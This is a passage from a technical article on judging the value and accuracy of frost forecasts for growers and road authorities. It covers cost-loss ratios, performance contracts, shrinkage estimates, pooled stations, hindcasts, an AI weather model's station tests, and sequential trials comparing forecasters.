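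The value index also depends on the assumed costs. Thornes and Stephenson recalculated it for other cost-loss ratios, always comparing the forecasts with salting on all 77 nights. When the ratio is above 33/77, or 0.43, never salting is cheaper than salting every night. The last column compares the forecasts with the cheaper of these two options, as they recommend in their definition of the index.

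| Cost-loss ratio | Value index as published | Against the cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

The value index also depends on which nights are counted. The winter had 151 nights. If the forecasts for the other 74 all correctly predicted no frost, counting those nights would raise the index from 0.23 to 0.71 at a ratio of 0.125. Almost all of that rise would come from comparing the forecasts with an authority that salts even on mild nights. Thornes and Stephenson therefore advise including only nights when the decision was in doubt. But their method of choosing those nights relied on the observed temperature, which an engineer doesn't know in the evening.

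### Paying a forecaster by results

The Highways Agency's guidance at the time was only that frost forecasts should be correct on 86% of nights when the road surface fell to 5 °C or below. The High Eggborough forecasts met this target with 67 correct nights out of 77, but would have missed it with 66. The 95% interval for their long-run share of correct nights is about 78 to 93%, which extends well below and above the target.

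Whether a provider passes this test in a single winter can therefore depend largely on luck. If nights are independent, a provider who is correct on 90% of nights in the long run would fail about one winter in seven, and one who is correct on only 82% would pass about one winter in six.

Thornes and Stephenson describe a performance-related contract worth £20,000, in which the provider earns £1,000 for each percentage point of accuracy above 86% and loses £2,000 for each point below. Over 77 nights, the score of a provider whose long-run accuracy is exactly 86% would typically vary by four points either way, enough for a bonus of £4,000 in one winter and a penalty of £8,000 in another. Because the penalties are larger, the provider would lose about £1,600 a year on average, even though its long-run accuracy meets the target.

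A target based on percent correct also encourages the wrong forecasts. It counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so a provider who wants the bonus should forecast frost only when it is more than 50% likely, but an authority with a cost-loss ratio of 0.125 needs a warning whenever frost is more than 12.5% likely.

Percent correct also gave the wrong ranking for two sets of snow forecasts at High Eggborough. Provider A was right on 63 of 77 days and provider B on 61. But A missed seven of the 16 snow days and gave seven false alarms, while B missed only one snow day and gave 15 false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.125, the value index was 0.08 for A and 0.64 for B.

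Thornes and Stephenson suggest writing the value index into contracts, once both sides have agreed on the cost-loss ratio. This would reward the right kind of forecast, but the payment would depend on very few nights. At High Eggborough, two more misses would have lowered percent correct by less than three points but turned a positive value index negative. A grower who wants a performance clause could instead base it on the average quantile score, which also penalizes warm errors more heavily than cold ones but uses the size of the error on every night.

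### What forecasts were worth in the Yakima Valley

Frost can destroy an orchard's blossom and leave nothing to protect on later nights, whereas a road starts each evening in the same condition. Katz, Murphy and Winkler allowed for this in their 1982 study of the Yakima Valley. They modelled each spring's nightly decisions as a Markov decision process, in which the best choice tonight depends on the present state of the crop and on what may happen later. For each stage of the crop's development, they used an S-shaped curve to relate the night's minimum temperature to the share of the crop lost.

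Such a problem has to be solved backwards, starting with the last night of the season, when only that night's costs matter. The calculation finds the best action that night for every possible state of the crop. It then moves to the night before, using those results as the value of whatever crop survives, and repeats this step back to the first night. Wilks shows that even two nights with a simple choice of whether to protect produce a fairly complicated decision tree.

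Based on this model's percentages and FAO's crop values, the 1970s forecasts were worth about $1,970 per hectare for apples, $1,240 for pears and $670 for peaches. According to FAO's summary, the forecasts went 48% of the way from climate records to a perfect forecast, but the error spreads it lists, 3.6 °C for climate records and 2.1 °C for the forecasts, give (3.6 − 2.1) / 3.6 = 42%. Rounding can't explain the gap, since it could raise the result only to about 44%. The 42% figure is safer because anyone can reproduce it from the spreads.

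Removing 42% of the spread gave apple growers about 65% of the value of a perfect forecast, and peach growers 49%. Forecasts can also score lower on value than on quality. In a chart by Liljas and Murphy, reproduced by the publisher Tudor Rose, snowstorm forecasts for road maintenance scored 0.725 on a scale of quality from 0 (climatology) to 1 (perfect), but 0.36 on the matching scale of value. The two studies may have measured quality differently, but neither is evidence that halving the error halves the cost.

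In the Yakima model, growers relied entirely on the forecast and made one irreversible decision early in the night. Stewart, Katz and Murphy (1984), in *Value of Weather Information*, found that growers in the valley also used temperature and dew point readings taken after the forecast came out, and decided repeatedly through the night whether to protect their crops. The 1982 figures probably overstate the forecast's value, because growers could use these readings to correct some of its errors before dawn. Stewart and colleagues made a first attempt at changing the model to match this behaviour.

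### Damage that grows with the cold

Frost damage increases gradually as the temperature falls, but the cost-loss rule treats it as all or nothing. The rule still works if the grower replaces pL with the average loss that protection would prevent. Suppose the share of the crop lost follows a smooth curve through the two values for apples in bloom, 10% at −2.2 °C and 90% at −3.9 °C, and a night's protection costs 5% of the whole crop's value. With the forecaster from the ten-night record, the action temperature is then −0.3 °C, compared with +0.3 °C when the grower treated −2.2 °C as the point of total loss.

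Besides killing buds, frost can scar the surviving fruit and lower its price. In *The Effects of Extreme Weather on Apple Quality*, Dalhaus, Schlenker and colleagues (2020) used records from 505 Swiss apple orchards between 1997 and 2014. Frost during flowering had no statistically significant effect on the weight of the harvest, but each hour at −4 °C cut the price by 1.76%. Five such hours in a night would cut it by nearly 9%, so L depends on how long the cold lasts as well as on the minimum temperature. These estimates include the effect of whatever protection the growers used, so an unprotected orchard could lose more.

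L can also differ between trees in the same orchard. After one freeze, Virginia Tech found all the king flowers (the central flower of each cluster) dead on Red Delicious trees but only 18% dead on Fuji, probably because the Fuji trees were slightly behind in development. A grower who can protect each block separately may need a different action temperature for each one.

### Protection that only partly works

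*Assessing costs and benefits of frost protection measures in fruit production* (Garming and Lüdeling, 2019) calculates the yield saved by multiplying the yield that frost would have destroyed by the share that the method can save. If a helicopter prevents only 60% of a $2,500 loss, L is $1,500 and the cost-loss ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.083. The action temperature in the worked example then falls from +0.3 to 0.0 °C.

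Protection can also be too weak for a very cold night. Suppose heaters warm the trees by 1 °C, and damage is total below −2.2 °C and absent above it. The heaters save the crop only if the unheated minimum would have been between −3.2 and −2.2 °C. For the same forecaster and a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, lighting them pays when the forecast is between about −4.6 and +0.2 °C. Below that range, the crop is probably lost even with the heaters on. With a ratio above about 0.32, the heaters never pay, because the probability that the minimum falls within that 1 °C band is never higher than about 0.32, whatever the forecast. These limits are less sharp if damage is gradual, since an extra degree will usually save some of the buds.

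Wind machines need an inversion to work, so a grower with a perfect forecast of the minimum temperature could still be unsure whether they would help. Growers who use them also need a forecast of the inversion. Washington State University's frost programme therefore combines forecasts and current bud stages with inversion measurements from a network of 60 towers.

### When water is short

Garming and Lüdeling advise growers who use sprinklers to check whether their water supply can cover several frost nights in a row. If it can't, a grower who runs the sprinklers tonight pays for pumping and also has less water for tomorrow.

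Suppose a grower has water for one night, the pumping cost is 5% of L, and tomorrow has a 40% chance of a damaging frost. Using the water tonight costs 0.05L, plus an average of 0.40L from leaving the crop unprotected tomorrow. Saving it means risking the crop tonight, and paying 0.05L tomorrow if the crop survives. The two choices cost the same on average when

0.45 = p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.42. With plenty of water, the grower should run the sprinklers when tonight's chance of damage is just over 5%, but with one night's supply the threshold rises to 42%. Tonight's decision therefore depends on tomorrow's forecast too. In the typical two-night Florida freeze, in which the second night does more damage, a grower who reacts only to the first night's forecast could run out of water at the worst time.

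### Decisions made during the night

Many growers today, like those Stewart and colleagues studied, leave the final decision until the air is already cold. The magazine Good Fruit Grower describes Conner Duim, who farms with his father in the Yakima Valley. His father used to watch the frost forecast, wait for an alarm at the house and spend an hour starting all the wind machines. The machines now start automatically as the temperature nears the level that damages buds. Duim still uses the forecast every day to make sure everything is ready.

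The hour that Duim's father needed adds to the safety margin. If the air cools by up to 1 °C an hour, the first machine has to start while the temperature is still as much as 1 °C above the critical level. With automatic machines, a false alarm in the evening forecast leads to little more than some unnecessary preparation, and a miss matters less as long as the equipment works. Growers still need the forecast for anything they must arrange in advance, such as a helicopter or workers to light frost candles.

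A reading taken in the orchard after sunset can also reduce the spread. FAO provides a method that predicts the minimum from the air temperature two hours after sunset. When fitted to ten frost nights in a Californian citrus district, the method had an RMSE of 0.65 °C. With an unbiased prediction of that accuracy and a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, the grower in the worked example would need to act only when the predicted minimum was −1.1 °C or lower. The spread on other nights would be larger, because FAO calculated the 0.65 °C from the same ten nights used to fit the method. FAO also warns that the method can predict too warm a minimum if a cold front passes or cold air drains into the orchard.

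Growers with sprinklers must then decide when to start them. They should turn the water on before the wet-bulb temperature falls to the critical temperature. The wet-bulb temperature allows for cooling by evaporation, so it is lower than the air temperature unless the air is saturated. UC Davis' *Forecasting Temperature Trends during a Radiation Frost Night* recommends starting as the wet-bulb temperature approaches either 0 °C or the critical temperature, depending on the value of the crop and the grower's concern about losses. Growers who are short of water, or whose soil becomes waterlogged, have more reason to work out the latest safe time to start.

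### Growers who cannot afford a bad year

The cost-loss rule minimizes a grower's average cost over many nights, but one bad night could bankrupt a grower with a large loan before the savings add up. Economists represent this with a utility function, in which each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. Wilks gives the example of someone who would rather have $1,000 for certain than toss a coin for $2,000 or nothing.

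Logarithmic utility, a common choice, makes the effect on the threshold easy to calculate. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.05, a grower who could lose half their wealth should protect when the chance of damage is above 3.7%, instead of 5%. One who could lose 90% should protect when it is above 2%. In the worked example, the action temperature rises from +0.3 °C to about +0.5 °C for the first grower and +0.8 °C for the second. These changes are smaller than those caused by not knowing the forecaster's spread.

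*The Value of Frost Forecasting* (Baquet, Halter and Conklin, 1976) estimated what forecasts were worth to orchard operators with different attitudes to risk. US Weather Service forecasts were worth an average of $5.39 per acre per day over the season, compared with $8.57 for perfect forecasts. The Weather Service forecasts were worth $4.73 to growers who cared only about maximizing profit, and $191.39 to growers who had no prior knowledge of the likelihood of frost. Prior knowledge therefore affected the value far more than attitude to risk did, and a forecast should not get credit for information that growers could have found in local climate records.

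### Why no single MAE is good enough

Suppose an orchard's spring minima average 5 °C with a standard deviation of 3.6 °C, and damage occurs at −2.2 °C. The temperature then reaches the damage threshold on about two nights in a 90-night spring. An unbiased forecaster has an MAE of 1.2 °C, which corresponds to a spread of 1.5 °C in its errors. The table shows the average cost over 100 nights for three growers, as a multiple of L. It counts each damaging night separately, even though a crop can be lost only once.

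| Cost-loss ratio | Best policy without a forecast | Protecting only if the forecast is −2.2 °C or lower | Protecting at the action temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 (always protect) | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 2.28 (never protect) | 1.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 2.28 (never protect) | 1.54 | 1.28 |

Used without a safety margin, the forecasts miss 55% of the damaging nights, because the coldest nights are often ones that turned out colder than anyone could foresee. For the grower with a ratio of 0.01, this costs more than protecting every night. With a margin of 3.5 °C, the same forecasts cut that grower's costs by 83%. The grower with a ratio of 0.2 needs a margin of only 1.3 °C and saves 44%.

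The row of the table that applies to a grower can depend on their equipment. Wind machines are expensive to buy but cheap to run, as Garming and Lüdeling point out, while frost candles cost little until the night they are needed, when they take a lot of labour. Two neighbours with identical trees could therefore have very different cost-loss ratios. The ratio also changes during the season, as the crop becomes more sensitive and the value at risk changes.

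A less accurate forecaster, with an MAE of 2.0 °C, would still save the grower whose ratio is 0.01 about 58%, but would save the grower whose ratio is 0.2 only about 14%. The first grower would need a margin of 5.8 °C and would have to protect on about 30% of nights, but would still pay only a third as much as if they used the better forecaster's temperatures with no margin.

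## What can be added to a short local record

A grower's safety margin depends on the forecaster's bias and spread, and ten nights give only rough estimates of both. Other stations and earlier years can supply some of the missing evidence. They help most with quantities that vary little from place to place.

### Weighing ten nights against other stations

Statisticians combine local and outside evidence by means of a prior, a description of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the local record. Suppose the long-run biases at many stations follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. The best estimate for one more station is then

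m + w × (local result − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

and SE is the standard error of the local result. The estimate moves from the local result towards the average of the other stations, which is why statisticians call this shrinkage. The table applies it to the ten-night bias and to an invented comparison of two good models, with m = 0 in both cases.

| | Bias at one site | Difference in MAE between two models |
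|---|---|---|
| Variation in the true values (τ) | 1.0 °C | 0.1 °C |
| Ten-night result | +0.5 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Standard error | 0.38 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Weight on the local result (w) | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Estimate after shrinkage | +0.44 °C | 0.03 °C |
| Local nights that would match the prior | 1.4 | 90 |

A short local record can correct a model's bias long before it can show which of two models is better. Biases vary so much between sites that the prior carries only as much information as 1.4 local nights, and ten nights far outweigh it. Two good models usually differ far less than site biases do, so a gap of 0.3 °C between them after ten nights is mostly luck. The leading model has only about a 62% chance of being the better one.

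The choice of prior also matters more for the ranking than for the bias. Doubling τ would raise the estimated bias only from 0.44 to 0.48 °C, but it would triple the estimated difference between the models, from 0.03 to 0.09 °C. Forecasters A and B differed by 0.35 °C over ten nights, with a standard error of 0.15 °C. The prior in the table reduces the estimated difference to 0.11 °C. A is still probably better, with about a 90% chance, but by much less than the measured 0.35 °C.

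On the ten nights alone, subtracting the average error seemed slightly worse than leaving the forecasts unchanged. But biases of 1 °C are common, and once we take that into account, subtracting 0.44 °C lowers the expected RMSE on new nights from 1.33 °C to 1.25 °C.

Shrinkage also makes a correction safer in the first days of a record. After n nights, the grower adds up the errors and divides by n + 1.44 instead of n. In the invented record, this running correction gives an RMSE of 1.30 °C on nights 2 to 10, compared with 1.37 °C for the full correction and 1.27 °C for none. Nine nights are too few to show which is best in the long run, but here shrinkage avoided most of the error that the full correction added.

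A grower can estimate τ from other stations' records. The forecaster's measured biases at those stations vary partly because of sampling error, so the grower subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the biases. If ten-night biases at 20 stations have a standard deviation of 1.07 °C and a standard error of 0.38 °C each, τ² is 1.14 − 0.14 = 1.0. The stations should resemble the orchard. If the orchard is in a frost hollow and the stations are at airports, the grower should assume a larger τ and rely more on the local nights.

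The same approach can turn a single forecast temperature into a probability. Krzysztofowicz and Evans (2008), in *Probabilistic Forecasts from the National Digital Forecast Database*, used Bayes' theorem, which updates a prior probability with new data, to combine a station's long climate record with a short record of official forecasts. The long record shows how often each temperature occurs, and the short one shows how forecasts relate to the temperatures that followed. They illustrated the method with daily highs at three stations, but a grower could use it for daily lows, because a nearby station may have decades of frost records even if the forecast archive covers only two springs.

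### Borrowing nights from nearby stations

Pooling several stations gives many more pairs of forecasts and observations. *Smarter Farming with AI* (Washington State Magazine, 2026) describes AgWeatherNet, a network of nearly 370 stations in Washington State that take readings every five minutes. The network has also begun to include growers' own weather stations.

Forecast errors at neighbouring stations are often similar on the same night, so each extra pair of forecast and observation adds less information than an independent pair would, as with frosts in the same cold spell. If the errors at any two of k stations have correlation ρ, one night at all k stations gives as much information about their shared bias as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent nights at one station.

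| Stations | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Adding stations can multiply the evidence from each night by at most 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between stations. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred stations at most double the evidence, and most of that gain comes from the first five.

Pooling is also a poor way to find the bias at one site. In the example above, the regional bias, even if known exactly, would typically differ from the orchard's by 1.0 °C, whereas ten local nights give the orchard's own bias with a standard error of 0.38 °C. Hagedorn, Hamill and Whitaker, in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts*, fitted corrections for 439 North American stations one at a time because they assumed a station's bias could differ from its neighbours'. Pooling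 works better for estimating the spread of the errors, their serial correlation, or the difference between two models, as long as these vary little within the region.

### False skill from mixed climates

Pooling records from places with different climates can make forecasts appear skillful when they aren't. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. Daily highs vary randomly around a fixed average, which is above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. Each island's forecasts are random draws from the same distribution as its temperatures, so they contain no information beyond the local climate.

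Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days and scored forecasts of whether the high on each of two islands would exceed zero. Any sensible skill score should be zero for these forecasts, and the scores were zero when both islands had the same climate. As the difference between the climates grew, the pooled scores rose towards 1. When the averages are two standard deviations apart, the equitable threat score is about 0.30 for the pooled islands, although it is zero on each island separately. The pooled calculation assumes that a high above zero is equally likely everywhere, so it counts the difference in climate between the islands as forecasting skill.

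Pooling forecasts for a frosty valley floor with those for a mild hillside would inflate a frost score, just as pooling March and May nights does. The inflation also makes forecasters harder to tell apart, because it raises the scores of both good and mediocre ones.

The effect can be large with real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of precipitation in a day across the United States. The equitable threat score was about 0.415 when they put every location in one table, but about 0.28 when they grouped the locations by how often such days occurred, scored each group and averaged the scores.

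A pooled score can also mainly reflect the places with the most events. In another simulation, forecasts for one island had no skill and forecasts for the other had a threat score of 0.53. The second island had far more of the warm days that counted as events and supplied over 98% of the hits, so the pooled score was 0.50. A regional frost score could likewise depend almost entirely on the few coldest stations.

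Hamill and Juras recommend scoring places with similar event frequencies together, then averaging the group scores. They also suggest defining the event relative to the local climate, such as the coldest 5% of nights at each station. This definition removes the false skill but may not answer the grower's question, because the temperature that kills blossom doesn't depend on how often the site gets that cold. Finally, they advise scoring a climatological forecast the same way to check that it gets zero.

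### Hindcasts and what makes them fair

Hindcasts can add decades of forecasts. ECMWF used its 2005 model to produce weekly hindcasts for Hagedorn and colleagues, covering the autumns of 1982 to 2001. Hamill and Whitaker's *Use of reforecasts for calibrating subseasonal prediction* describes a larger set from the US agency NOAA, with ten model runs for every day over about 30 years, starting in 1980.

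An orchard with three to nine frosts each spring would have 60 to 180 frosts in 20 years of daily hindcasts. That is enough to test whether a forecaster misses fewer than one frost in 20, if the frosts are reasonably independent. Weekly hindcasts would cover only about 9 to 26 of those frosts. Hindcasts supply forecasts but not observations, so a grower whose thermometer has been running for two years can compare the older ones only with readings from a nearby station with a longer record.

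A grower may not need hindcasts to correct a bias in overnight forecasts. Hagedorn and colleagues corrected ECMWF's forecasts for autumn 2005 using either the 20 years of hindcasts or only the previous 30 days. The results were about equally good at short lead times, but the hindcasts helped more at longer ones, partly because forecast errors are more persistent there. Hagedorn and colleagues estimated that 30 days were equivalent to about 20 independent days at short lead times but only 10 at long ones. In their tests with the hindcasts, subtracting the average error accounted for 60–80% of the improvement in ECMWF's forecasts, and that average is the easiest thing to estimate from a short record.

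Hindcasts can show how a forecaster will do next spring only if they use the same model version as next spring's forecasts and the same method of estimating the weather at the start of each run. NOAA planned its set to match its 2011 live system in both respects. The ECMWF set did not fully match, because the 2005 forecasts used a newer method of estimating the starting weather. Hagedorn and colleagues suspected that this difference changed the short-range biases and made the hindcasts look less useful than they were.

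The test years must also be kept out of the data used to fit the model or any correction. When Hagedorn and colleagues corrected a hindcast from 1983, they left 1983 out of the data used to fit the correction. AI models need more care because they are trained directly on past weather. If a model's training data run up to 2025, they include spring 2024, so a hindcast for that spring cannot test the model fairly.

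The model should receive only data that had arrived by the time of the decision. An analysis labelled midnight can include observations made up to three hours later, and it takes several more hours to reach users. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) assumes a total delay of seven hours for Google's model of the same name. If a grower checks at 6 p.m. for the temperature at 6 a.m., the forecast therefore has a nominal lead time of 19 hours. Using the model's 12-hour accuracy would overstate how well it performs in practice.

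### WeatherNext 3 at unfamiliar stations

WeatherNext 3, described in September 2026, provides a good example of a test on unfamiliar places. Most global AI models learn only from gridded analyses. This one also learned from thermometer readings at airports, in regional station networks and at sea, so it can predict the temperature at any point on the globe. Rasp and colleagues withheld a random 5% of the land stations from training, including roughly 250 of about 5,000 airport stations in the METAR reporting system. They trained the test version on data through 2023 and scored it on all of 2024.

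At airports withheld from training, the model's CRPS for temperature at short lead times was up to 30% lower than that of the previous model, WeatherNext 2, and up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble. The model did only a few per cent better at stations it had trained on, so most of the improvement carried over to new places.

These results are a strong reason to try the model in an orchard. But part of its advantage is that it learned from stations how to correct the grid's errors, while the competing forecasts were adjusted only for height. A grower who corrects each forecast with local readings would probably find a smaller gap between them.

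An average over airports also doesn't show how much the forecast would improve at any one site. If the improvement over WeatherNext 2 averaged 30% but varied between sites with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about one site in 15 would get worse forecasts from the new model. Orchards may vary even more than airports, which are usually flat and open. For each site, the model receives the elevation, whether the site is on land or sea, the time, and weather information interpolated from a grid with cells about 11 km wide. Two neighbouring fields at the same elevation would get almost the same forecast, even if cold air drained into one of them.

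The training data may also have lacked some readings from the coldest hollows. To remove faulty readings, Rasp and colleagues discarded any training temperature that differed from the ERA5 analysis by more than 5 °C. On a calm, clear night, a correct reading from a deep hollow could fail that check. They did not apply the check to the test data, so the scores include such readings from the withheld stations.

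The scores are for temperatures at particular hours, but a grower needs to know the lowest temperature of the night. A single run of the model can be too warm worldwide for six hours and then too cold for the next six. The lowest values from each run could therefore be too cold, even if the range of temperatures at each hour is right.

The live version differs from the one tested on 2024 data because its training continued until 30 June 2026. Rasp and colleagues tested it from 1 July to 11 August and again found that its temperature errors were much lower than those of a leading AI competitor, though they caution that small differences over six weeks may not mean much. The test period included no spring frosts in the Northern Hemisphere, so the first fair test for growers there will be spring 2027.

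Evidence like this can set the prior mean. Suppose tests elsewhere suggest that a new model's MAE is 0.3 °C lower than the old one's, give or take 0.2 °C from site to site. If the new model's MAE is then 0.1 °C higher over ten nights in the orchard, with a standard error of 0.3 °C on that difference, the combined estimate is still that its MAE is 0.18 °C lower.

A frost model needs the same kind of test. Zhou, Lipman and colleagues (2022), in *Intelligent Spatial Interpolation-based Frost Prediction Methodology using Artificial Neural Networks*, built one for Australian sites with no thermometer. They divided 75 weather stations into five groups and predicted temperatures for each group with a model trained on the other four. They also tested it on the following winter. It detected up to 92.55% of the times when the temperature was below 0 °C. But it predicted only the next hour's minimum,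 which leaves a grower little time to prepare. The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms.

### Planning a trial in the orchard

To find out which of two forecasters is better in one orchard, a grower has to make several decisions before the season begins:

1. Choose one main score, such as the average quantile score or the MAE, and the critical temperature for counting misses and false alarms. A grower who picks the score afterwards can usually find one that favours either forecaster.
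2. Fix the lead time by saving both forecasts at the same hour each evening. WeatherNext 3 produces a new forecast every hour, so the figure on a website the next morning may come from a run made just before dawn.
3. Include every night of the frost season. Mild nights reveal false alarms, and a missing forecast should be recorded as missing.
4. Run a reference alongside, such as the blend of climatology and last night's minimum. For a paid forecast, the free forecast with a simple local correction is a tougher and more useful comparison.
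5. Decide how to correct the forecasts, using only earlier nights, and apply the same rule to both.

The length of the trial depends on the smallest difference in MAE that would change the grower's choice. Suppose that difference is 0.2 °C, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.47 °C, as they did for A and B. Under the power formula for the t-test, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 43 independent nights. If differences on successive nights have a correlation of 0.3, the trial needs about 80 nights, or most of one spring. Detecting a difference of 0.1 °C would take four times as long.

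The scatter of 0.47 °C comes from only ten nights. The real value could be almost twice as large, in which case the trial would need to be more than three times as long. A grower can recalculate the scatter after a month, without looking at who is ahead, and extend the trial if necessary.

### Checking before the trial ends

Checking the scores every week and stopping once one forecaster has a significant lead makes a false winner more likely, because the lead goes up and down by chance and each check is another opportunity to catch it at a high point. If two forecasters are equally good and the nights are independent, a single test at the 5% level gives a false winner 5% of the time. Testing after every tenth night of a 100-night trial raises that to about 19%, and testing every night raises it to about 37%.

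Stopping early also exaggerates the lead. With a scatter of 0.47 °C, a difference must be at least about 0.3 °C to be significant after ten nights. If the trial stops then because the difference is significant, the measured lead will be at least that large, even if the real one is 0.1 °C. Continuing past the planned end because the result was inconclusive causes a similar problem. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) notes that either practice invalidates the test's error rate unless the test corrects for it.

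Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as bets against the claim being tested, in a game that would be fair if the claim were true. Suppose the claim is that A is no more likely than B to be closer on any night. A bettor starts with $1 and stakes 40% of the current total on A each night, which multiplies the total by 1.4 when A is closer and by 0.6 when B is. If the claim is true, the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The grower can therefore check every morning and declare A the winner if the total reaches $20.

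A was closer on eight of the ten nights, so the bettor would have 1.4⁸ × 0.6² = $5.31. This amount is some evidence for A, but it is well below $20. If A were really closer on 70% of nights, reaching $20 would typically take about 40 nights. To allow for either forecaster being better, the grower can run a second bet on B and require one of the two bets to reach $40.

Like the sign test, this bet can mislead when wins come in runs, and the total could pass $20 even if B is better over the whole season. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed tests of the average difference that avoid this problem. They also provide a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval for the average difference so far after every forecast. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true values, so the grower can stop whenever one excludes zero. The method doesn't assume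 that nights are independent or that the forecasters' accuracy stays constant.

In their simulations, when intervals were checked repeatedly, ordinary ones missed the true value at some point in far more than 5% of runs, while the main version of the confidence sequence never did. But the confidence sequence gives wider intervals than the ordinary method. In a favourable case, with normally distributed differences of known scatter and a sequence tuned for night 90, its interval is about 1.5 times as wide on that night. It is wider still early on. After ten nights, A's lead of 0.35 °C would have an interval of about −0.2 to +0.9 °C, compared with +0.01 to +0.69 °C from the t-test.

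Choe and Ramdas also compared three ways of correcting rain forecasts at four European airports, with 1,128 to 1,809 forecasts at each. At Brussels, one method was ahead of another as early as 2012. It was no longer clearly better from late 2012 to late 2015, but it regained its lead in 2016. At London Heathrow, none of the three was clearly better than another, even after more than a thousand forecasts.

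Their main method needs a limit on how much two scores can differ on one night. For absolute errors, the grower knows that limit in the evening, because the two errors cannot differ by more than the gap between the two forecasts. Forecasts made several days ahead need a different version of the test, because the grower receives the next forecast before finding out whether the last one was right. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that multiplying the bets together is not valid in that case.

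A sequential test lets a grower compare two models often, but a grower who follows six models has 15 pairs to compare. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends Choe and Ramdas's approach to several forecasters. The method starts with all of them and drops each one when the evidence shows that it is worse than another, so the grower may still have most of the six after a single spring.
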